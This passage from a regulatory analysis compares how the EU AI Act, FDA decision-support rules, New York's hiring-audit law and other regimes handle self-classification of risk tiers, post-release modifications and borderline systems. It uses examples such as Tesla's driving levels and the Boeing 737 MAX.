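US law gives the human reviewer more weight in medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but in 2016 Congress removed certain programs that advise health professionals from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion and, like the Commission's draft, isn't binding. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the current version dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance.

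A software function has to meet four criteria to leave the device category:

1. It is not for acquiring or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It is for displaying, analysing or printing medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is for supporting or giving recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
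4. It is for letting that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The function must meet all four conditions, whereas a system can use the AI Act's filter by meeting any one of its conditions. A reviewable explanation is therefore not enough on its own. Software that measures a tumour on a scan, or that advises patients instead of professionals, is still a device however clearly it explains its results.

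To meet the fourth criterion, the software has to give the professional something to check. The law firm Katten describes this as the relevant information about the patient, together with what is known and unknown, so that professionals can apply their own judgement. This is stricter than requiring a person to approve the output. A doctor who sees only "prescribe drug A" can approve or reject it but can't review the reasons for it.

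The FDA treats software that gives a single, specific recommendation as failing the third criterion. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. This applies, for example, to software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still oversees the same software if it predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, perhaps because a doctor would have less time to question the result. It also does so if the software adds genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

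Unlike the Commission's approach to human review, the American approach gives developers a reason to make their software's advice easier to check. But it suits advice about one patient better than a ranking of many applicants. A doctor can compare a recommendation with the patient's chart. A recruiter who receives a shortlist of 30 from 1,000 applications can check the reasons given for those 30, but would have to read the other 970 CVs to find out whether the tool had wrongly left anyone out. The justifications that Schnurr's recruiting tool writes would not solve this, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached the ranking.

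The FDA also classifies each function separately. When a product has one function that is a device and another that isn't, the agency assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, by contrast, one listed use can put a whole assistant in the high-risk tier. The FDA's method is more proportionate for a hospital program with separate modules for reading scans and looking up guidelines.

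The FDA's four criteria for decision-support software would be harder to apply to a chat assistant than to software with a separate function for each use, because the same function may handle requests that meet the criteria and requests that don't. A doctor could ask the assistant to summarise a treatment guideline and then upload a phone photograph of a patient's rash. The FDA counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose, so the second request would fail the first criterion, which excludes analysis of medical images, if the maker intended that use. Since all four criteria refer to what the software is intended to do, the FDA would have to work out what the maker of a general assistant intended it for.

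## Who assigns the tier, and how consistently

Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first classification of its own system and would also bear the costs of a higher tier. AI companies rate their own models in much the same way. This does little harm in clear cases, because a company that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants can hardly deny that the tool is high-risk. But the provider of a borderline system can choose the tier that costs less to comply with and still have a reasonable argument for it.

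### What a provider gains from the lower tier

The saving can be large for a small company. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites a 2021 estimate by researchers for the European Commission. By that estimate, a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the Act for one product. The median start-up in the study had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on its tier, so compliance could take roughly a tenth to a fifth of that.

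The fine for choosing the wrong tier may be smaller than the saving on compliance. The Act caps fines for breaching a provider's duties at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks at most €150,000, which is less than the lowest estimate of compliance costs. If it puts its chance of getting caught at 1 in 20, its expected fine is at most €7,500.

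An authority can fine a company that classifies its system too low, order it to meet the duties it missed, or take its product off the market. The law firm Gowling WLG warns that the company's reputation may also suffer, and that a company that classifies too high can end up paying for work it didn't need to do.

Some companies probably err toward the higher tier. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) assumes that companies in doubt will choose the high-risk tier to stay out of trouble. But it also reports that vendors find customers very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk, which gives vendors another reason to claim the lower tier. Nobody can check which tendency is stronger, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

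### Claiming the Article 6(3) filter

A provider can claim the filter without anyone's approval. It must document its reasons, register the system, and give its assessment to a national authority on request.

The Commission wanted to abolish this registration. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The Parliament and the Council then kept the duty, as Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains, but shortened the entry. The 2026 amendments delete the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available.

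The entry still includes the system's name, its intended purpose and the condition that the provider relies on, as the older list in Statewatch's *Annex II* shows. Someone who looks up a CV parser can therefore learn that its maker considers it preparatory, but not why. The deletion saves very little work, since the provider must write the full assessment anyway and could have copied a few sentences from it. An authority in Portugal also can't tell from the entry whether the system is on sale there.

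Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section of the database that the public can't see. Under Article 49, those entries don't even have to name the condition.

An authority can later overrule a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk. It evaluates the system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. If the evaluation confirms this, then according to the European Commission's *Article 80* summary, the authority orders the provider to comply and, if the system is in use outside the authority's own country, informs the Commission and other member states.

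The authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties, or one that fails to correct a mistake. In a borderline case, it will struggle to prove that the provider meant to avoid the duties, because the provider has a written argument from before the release. The worst likely outcome for such a provider is that it has to start complying later than it should have.

### How often people agree

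Self-classification would matter less if the rules gave nearly everyone the same answer, but in the first large test, in 2023, the risk level of 40% of systems was unclear. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in industry, sorted 106 business systems under the drafts of the Act then in circulation. It found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk ones (42%) and one that might be prohibited. The other 42 were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to about 58%.

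Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. appliedAI was unsure how to classify seven of ten systems in accounting and finance, but only one of 14 in marketing and sales. European officials who discussed the unclear cases with appliedAI thought most could fall into the lower tier, so classification depended partly on who was reading the draft.

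These figures are out of date. The analysis did not apply the Article 6(3) filter, and appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that missing information about some systems contributed to the unclear results. Better descriptions would have settled some of the 42 unclear cases without any change to the law.

For its 2026 study, the institute applied the final Act to 628 German start-ups. Software collected 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites, and five language models from 2024 and early 2025 voted on the tier of each. Two experienced reviewers then checked the results. The institute gave each company the tier of its riskiest product and set aside 69 companies that it couldn't classify. One of them sells battery-analysis software, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or a regulated product.

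Of the remaining 559 companies, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, well above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission had predicted in 2021. Some of the 142 might qualify for the filter, which the institute again left out. The models' vote matched the final label for 501 companies, or 89.6%:

| Final label | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency duties | Models chose low-risk |
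|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, so the 89.6% does not measure agreement between independent judges. The reviewers overruled the models 58 times, and 57 of those changes moved a company to a lower tier. The models may have been too cautious, or the reviewers may have questioned high-tier labels more closely than low-tier ones, in which case the study would have missed some high-risk companies. The rate also leaves out the 69 companies that nobody could classify, which are the most relevant to borderline systems. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 80%.

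In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems from their documentation. All five rated the first system, which ranks CVs, as high-risk. The second system outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them, which might count as biometric categorisation. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one couldn't tell.

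The researchers chose the second system because its classification was contestable, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are, but it does suggest that expertise alone won't settle them. The experts mostly accepted the facts the researchers' software had drawn from the documentation, answering yes to 62 of 72 questions about whether a fact was right. But the documentation was so thin that, of the 44 facts the software uses to determine a tier, it found no value for 38 in one system and 39 in the other.

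Most companies will rely on people with less legal training. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of one very large company classify their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws require a third-party assessment. The observed employees also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", and several misjudged the bans because they thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for. The study measured difficulty and confidence, so its figures don't show how many employees confidently chose the wrong tier.

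*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) measures how consistently raters classified the Act's requirements, rather than AI systems. Four raters independently sorted 87 requirements into categories. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across pairs of raters. Agreement was highest for duties to keep documents and lowest where raters had to judge which risks were specific to AI. The raters had similar professional backgrounds, so they may have misread the requirements in the same ways.

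AI tools classify clear-cut cases fairly well. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that a tool tested on generated scenarios found 88% of the high-risk systems, and that 82% of those it labelled high-risk were. It had more trouble separating the two lowest tiers, whose limits the Act doesn't state as explicitly. Newer models may score higher, but a scenario generated to illustrate one tier is easier to classify than a real product that its website describes vaguely.

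### New York's hiring law

The people who decide whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies can do so without leaving a record of their decision. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools since July 2023 to hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates.

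The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. Auditors commonly flag ratios below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. An employer that expects a ratio that low has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

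The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose score is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion that people reached. The law doesn't apply to an employer that gives the score and the interview 40% each, but it would apply if the employer gave the score 45% and the interview 35%. Job applicants can't see these weights, and recruiters might not use fixed weights.

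For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and transparency notices from 13. Because employers have so much discretion over whether their tools are covered by the law, the study does not conclude that the more than 95% without audit reports were breaking it.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. If 5% did, or about 20 employers, the 18 that published reports amount to 92% compliance. If half did, compliance was about 9%. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may use one that doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered, or may be ignoring the law. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know which tools each employer had bought and how its recruiters used them.

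DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's later audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to AI Audits USA, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Some of the low compliance therefore looks real, and the city had missed most of it. But these were only potential violations, and several could belong to one company, so the audit doesn't establish how many employers had wrongly exempted themselves.

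The EU does better in this respect because a provider that claims the filter must register, so an authority can at least count the claims and choose some to examine. A provider that decides its program isn't AI, or that its use isn't a listed one, doesn't register and is as hard to find as an exempt employer in New York.

### Driving automation levels

Carmakers declare their own tier as well. The standard SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, it does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody has to take over. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a car that can drive for an hour without help is still Level 2 if its maker intends a driver to supervise.

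California required permits for testing autonomous cars only from Level 3 upwards. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, Tesla classified the city-driving feature of its Full Self-Driving software as Level 2. Tesla could therefore let customers try the feature on public roads without the permits and reports that the state required from companies testing autonomous cars. In January 2022, the department wrote to Tesla that it was reconsidering its earlier acceptance of that classification, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of outside experts.

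Tesla's advertising suggested a higher level of automation than the official one. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". By then, Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the name of the newer software. A carmaker can gain from advertising a high level of automation, which attracts buyers, while reporting a low official level, which brings fewer duties. The European Commission would read a provider's advertising and legal terms together, but J3016 has no such rule.

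In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation (PE25012) into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and entering the wrong lane. In its opening document, NHTSA treats the software as a Level 2 system, which needs an attentive driver, and says it will examine whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. This is a useful test of a self-declared level, because if a car runs a red light before an attentive driver can react, the driver isn't able to supervise it as the maker claims.

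### What outside review would cost

An independent reviewer could remove the provider's conflict of interest, but existing reviews usually start too late to do so. New York's bias auditors are independent, yet an employer hires one only after deciding that the law covers its tool. Under the AI Act, any required outside conformity assessment also begins after the provider has accepted the high-risk tier.

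Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, says the Act deliberately relies on self-assessment to reduce administrative burdens and avoid routine dependence on third parties. The workload of outside review supports that choice. If two reviewers each spent a day on each of the 2,451 uses in the start-up study, they would need about 4,900 working days in total, or some 22 years of one person's work. The study covers only start-ups in one member state, and most of their products are clearly low-risk.

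Europe is also short of assessors. EU lawmakers said the slow creation of national assessment systems contributed to the burden that led them to postpone the high-risk duties. As a stopgap, the EU's amendments let bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so these bodies will need full designation to continue.

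Even a review that starts from a specific suspicion can be slow. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems is misclassified, it has to ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If a start-up had to wait that long for approval before every release, it could lose its market to a competitor.

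Reviewers would also be inconsistent. If one of the five experts had ruled alone on the medical imaging system, the provider might have received high-risk duties, a ban or no answer, depending on which expert it was. Using several reviewers and publishing their reasons would make later decisions more predictable, but would cost more and take longer.

Reviewing every classification before release is therefore hard to justify, but random checks would be feasible. If an authority checked 200 randomly chosen filter claims and found 20 of them wrong, it could estimate the overall error rate at 10%, plus or minus about four percentage points. Having two reviewers judge each file separately would also produce an agreement rate, which the studies so far lack. The authority would have to request all 200 assessments from the providers because the register no longer includes a summary of their reasons,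 and the sample would still miss providers that never registered.

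## When a system changes after it has been classified

A reviewer can only check a system as it is on the day of the review. Later, the provider retrains the model, customers change the settings, and suppliers replace components. Requiring a new assessment after every change would lead providers to delay useful repairs, but never requiring one would let a provider have a modest system assessed and then turn it into something else. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

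### What counts as a substantial modification

Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. An unplanned repair to a broken login page normally does neither. Extending a CV-ranking tool to score video interviews could affect its compliance and alter its purpose.

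The word "affect" is vague, since an update that makes a system more accurate also affects how well it meets the accuracy requirement. The wording on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page is even broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, with a new operating system as one example. Read literally, it could require a new assessment after a routine server upgrade.

Schnurr uses the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product rules, to interpret the definition. As a rule of thumb, he considers a change substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, so an ordinary server upgrade wouldn't count as substantial.

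The Act exempts planned changes, but it is clearest about systems that keep learning in use, such as a fraud detector that adjusts itself every night. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Many commercial models instead stay fixed until somebody releases a retrained version, so their providers have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned". A provider that writes "we will retrain the model from time to time" has foreseen the retraining but set no limit on how the model may change. It would make sense to require limits in both cases, because an applicant rejected by a changed model is no better off if it changes once a year instead of every night.

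After a substantial modification, the system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it. This may take less work than the first assessment, because the Blue Guide doesn't require a provider to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. For hiring, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses, the provider also does the assessment itself, with no outside body. This means the provider judges whether its own change was substantial, and it has the same incentive to choose the cheaper answer as when it first classified the system.

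### Who becomes the provider

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, as does one that changes a system's purpose. The original provider must help, including by giving access for testing, under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also let authorities fine a company that doesn't cooperate.

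The exception for providers that clearly rule out changing their system into a high-risk one hardly fits a system that was high-risk from the start, so a vendor of hiring software probably can't use it.

The vendor may not know that it has been replaced as the provider, though. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about a modification. A vendor could keep sending updates to a system it is no longer responsible for, and the customer would have to work out how each update affected its own changes.

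### Four changes to a hiring system

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. It feeds the system performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment didn't anticipate it. He then describes four smaller changes without deciding whether they are substantial modifications.

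In one, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. This probably counts. The vendor's old test results describe a model that no longer does the ranking, and a newer model can be more accurate overall while treating some applicants worse. The vendor might avoid a new assessment if the first one specified how it would test a replacement and what results it would accept. (The one-third compute rule doesn't settle this, because it concerns responsibility for a modified model, not whether the hiring system still complies.)

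Using the system for every job the retailer advertises probably counts too, at least if the vendor assessed it only for entry-level roles. The intended purpose includes the context of use, and a model tested on shop assistants may rank accountants poorly. But all these jobs fall under the same listed use, recruitment, and Schnurr finds an expansion within one listed use harder to judge than a move to a different listed use. Extending the system to warehouse assistants would be easier to defend than extending it to accountants.

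Periodic retraining on the latest twelve months of applications probably isn't a substantial modification if the vendor planned it and set limits. Suppose the assessed version shortlisted 30% of men and 28% of women, and the plan allows retraining as long as the women's rate is at least 90% of the men's. If the retrained version shortlists 30% of men and 26% of women, the ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.87, below the plan's limit. Because the retailer ran the retraining, it might become the provider if it used that version. If the plan had set no limit, somebody would have to decide whether 0.87 affects compliance, and the Act gives no figure for this.

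Adjusting the score weights or the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu is the change least likely to count, because the vendor built the menu and clearly expected customers to use it. Yet new weights can change the outcome as much as a new model can. Suppose one applicant scores 90 for experience and 50 on a skills test, while another scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, the second applicant wins by 72.5 to 70. If experience counts for 80%, the first wins by 82 to 65. The vendor should therefore test the whole range of settings it offers, or offer a narrower range. A customer that goes beyond the documented range has a weaker claim that the vendor foresaw the change.

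All four answers depend on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work before release but leaves room for later changes, while a narrow one means the vendor and its customers have more to reassess later. Since no outside body checks a hiring system's assessment in advance, a vendor could also claim to have foreseen many changes while testing very few of them.

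Schnurr recommends that the European Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. EU guidance on medical devices already has examples and a flowchart for software changes. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, an update is assessed by whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed guidelines on substantial modification among those planned for 2026.

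### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), as the European Union amended it in July, the Act generally applies to a high-risk system released before the high-risk duties begin only if its design changes significantly after that date. The duties begin in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Commission's May draft still gives the earlier cut-off of 2 August 2026. The bans apply to older systems too. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

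Under recital 39 of the amendments, the exemption also covers units sold after the deadline, as long as the provider lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same. For example, a vendor that sold a hiring system to one customer in November 2027 could sell the unchanged system to hundreds more in 2029 without additional obligations.

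Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the EU AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that such a hiring system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it, Shadow AI Watch reports. In 2021, the EU's data protection bodies objected to exempting systems already on the market, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

It is also unclear how to judge a change to a system that predates the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 177* page, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the test for a substantial modification is whether the provider planned the change in its first conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had. A provider might also argue that a change can't affect compliance with requirements that never applied. It makes more sense to treat every change as unplanned and ask whether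 it would have affected compliance if the requirements had applied. The recital also mentions changes of purpose, while the article mentions only changes of design, so the status of an unchanged system with a new use is uncertain.

The exemption gives vendors a reason not to improve old systems. If a vendor discovers that its tool underrates women, retraining it might trigger all the high-risk duties, while leaving it alone would not. Other laws, such as the ban on sex discrimination, may still require the vendor to correct it.

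However, few products built on general-purpose models can stay unchanged for long, because model companies withdraw old versions. A hiring tool that loses its model has to move to a new one, and that is the change most likely to end its exemption. The exemption will probably last longest for self-contained models, such as a bank's regression scorecard, that can run for years without a supplier.

### A hospital alarm that nobody touched

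Comparing a system with its own earlier version can also miss harm that appears elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B advises on anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C raises an alarm on the ward when a patient's condition worsens, with tighter limits for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest.
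- System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor releases a routine update that recalibrates the model on a larger, more recent group of patients. The new version is more accurate for elderly people, and a change plan from the first assessment covers it, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But it can change which patients count as high-risk, and C's vendor set the alarm limits for the old scores.

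Suppose 500 patients deteriorate after surgery in a year. The alarm catches 95% of those whom A flagged as high-risk and 80% of the others. If the update reduces the number flagged from 400 to 300, the results change as follows:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 300 |
| Caught among them, at 95% | 380 | 285 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 100 | 200 |
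| Caught among them, at 80% | 80 | 160 |
| Total caught | 460 | 445 |
| Missed | 40 | 55 |

The alarm now misses 15 more patients, an increase of more than a third, although it works just as before for each group. To catch 460 patients again, it would have to catch 87.5% of the unflagged ones instead of 80%, which would probably mean tighter limits and more false alarms. These figures are invented, and a recalibration that flagged more patients would have the opposite effect.

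Each vendor could honestly report that nothing was wrong, because A's tests would show an improvement and C's vendor would have no new version to test. Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other AI systems in their monitoring "where relevant", but C's vendor can do little if nobody tells it about A's update. As Schnurr notes, the Act contains little on how companies in the chain should notify one another. The Commission's draft rule on treating connected systems as one doesn't clearly help either, because it concerns the uses in Annex III and the clinical systems here are medical devices.

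The hospital is best placed to notice the problem because only it sees all four systems. It could run both versions of A side by side for a few weeks and compare how many patients each flags. A large drop in that number would show up quickly, whereas 15 extra missed cases spread over a year might look like chance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a safety function that changed so much that its classification no longer fit is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers wrote the rules MCAS followed, so it was not a learned system.

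The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. As originally designed, it activated only at high speed, when both the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

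In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight after flight tests showed handling problems at low speed as well. The tail has less effect when an aircraft flies slowly, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. It also removed the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft can reach a steep angle without a high g-force. A false reading from one angle sensor was now enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement but the false reading continued, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

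Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and it kept that rating. Under US certification guidance, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. MCAS could not have relied on one sensor at a time if Boeing had rated such an activation catastrophic.

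The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A real fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had much more to deal with than the test pilots. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

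The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the certification in 2019. It found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that the documents Boeing gave the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not.

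Boeing also had reasons to make MCAS look like a small change. The House committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which employees worried that presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system.

A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. These included Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the reliance on a single sensor, but also a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records, so the unrevised rating was not the only cause. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

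Boeing expanded MCAS before airlines began flying the MAX, so the expansion would not have been a substantial modification under a definition like the AI Act's, which covers only changes after release. But the mistake would have been the same after release. The rating depended on how far MCAS could move the tail, what could activate it and how pilots would react. Boeing changed the first two without properly testing pilots' reactions. The review panel recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, and the hospital's alarm would have needed a similar check.

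### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a medical device along with a plan for future changes to it, called a predetermined change control plan. The company can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the agreed method.

Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan has three parts. The company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results an update must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

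Suppose a program finds 94% of wrist fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated version still finds at least 93% overall and at least 90% in every age group. The company could not release an update under the plan if it found 95% overall but only 88% in children. Adding hip fracture detection would be outside the plan and would normally need a separate review.

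In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan for later changes to the software, before Congress had written such plans into law. Caption Guidance helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's public list had passed 1,000 AI devices by the end of 2024, and the large majority had gone through review without such a plan.

These plans are stricter than the AI Act's exemption for planned changes in one respect. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, so the company can't justify later changes with a vague statement about retraining. In the EU, an outside body would check the plan for many medical devices, but the vendor of a hiring system would approve its own.

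The main objection is that small changes can add up, even if each one follows the plan. If a badly written plan let each update of the fracture program be up to one percentage point worse than the version before it, six updates could take it from detecting 94% of fractures to 88%, doubling the number it misses. Testing might not reveal any single drop, because a fresh sample of 400 fractures each time gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points either way.

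The FDA's guidance partly addresses this by asking for the combined effect of all the planned changes, but the company must predict that effect before making any of them. Congress also prevented the drift from spreading to other products. A new device seeking clearance because it resembles one with a change plan must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one the company has since changed.

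Schnurr suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification under the AI Act, though he acknowledges that this would add to providers' work. A safeguard that takes less work is to test every update against both the originally assessed version and the previous one. A fixed minimum, like the 93% in the fracture plan, has much the same effect. The company would need to replace some of the test cases over time, because a developer who keeps reusing them can end up tuning the model to them.

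Such a test would detect the fracture program's slow decline, but it covers only one product at a time. The hospital's updated risk score would pass easily, because the new version was more accurate than the original.

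## Rules designed for borderline systems

A regulator who can't settle which tier a system belongs in still has to decide what its provider must do in the meantime. Any default will sometimes be wrong, either by putting too many duties on a harmless system or too few on a dangerous one. The rules that legislators, engineers and AI companies use differ mainly in which of these mistakes they allow.

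### What each mistake costs

Suppose strict oversight of a system costs 1 million and would prevent 50 million of harm if the system turned out to be dangerous. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, strict oversight pays on average when:

p × 50 million > 1 million

Strict treatment is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the system is harmful, is above 2%, so a regulator who was 95% sure that the system was harmless should still be strict. If the possible harm were 5 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The basic argument for precaution when harm could be severe is that a missing safeguard can cost far more than the limited sum wasted on a needless one.

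The calculation assumes that strict oversight prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only part, the break-even chance rises:

| Harm from a dangerous system | Share that strict oversight prevents | Strict oversight pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | All | 0.02% |
| 50 million | All | 2% |
| 50 million | 10% | 20% |
| 50 million | 1% | Never |

In the last row, strict oversight would save only 500,000 even if the system were certain to be dangerous. This could happen if the duties were mostly paperwork, or if anyone could get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model. Nobody has measured the share for the AI Act's high-risk duties, since they don't apply yet.

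The argument also fails when p is a guess. If one expert puts it at 0.5% and another at 8%, they reach opposite conclusions from the same 2% line. Very large harms make this worse, because a made-up chance of 1 in 10,000 multiplied by a harm of 1 trillion would justify spending 100 million on almost any system.

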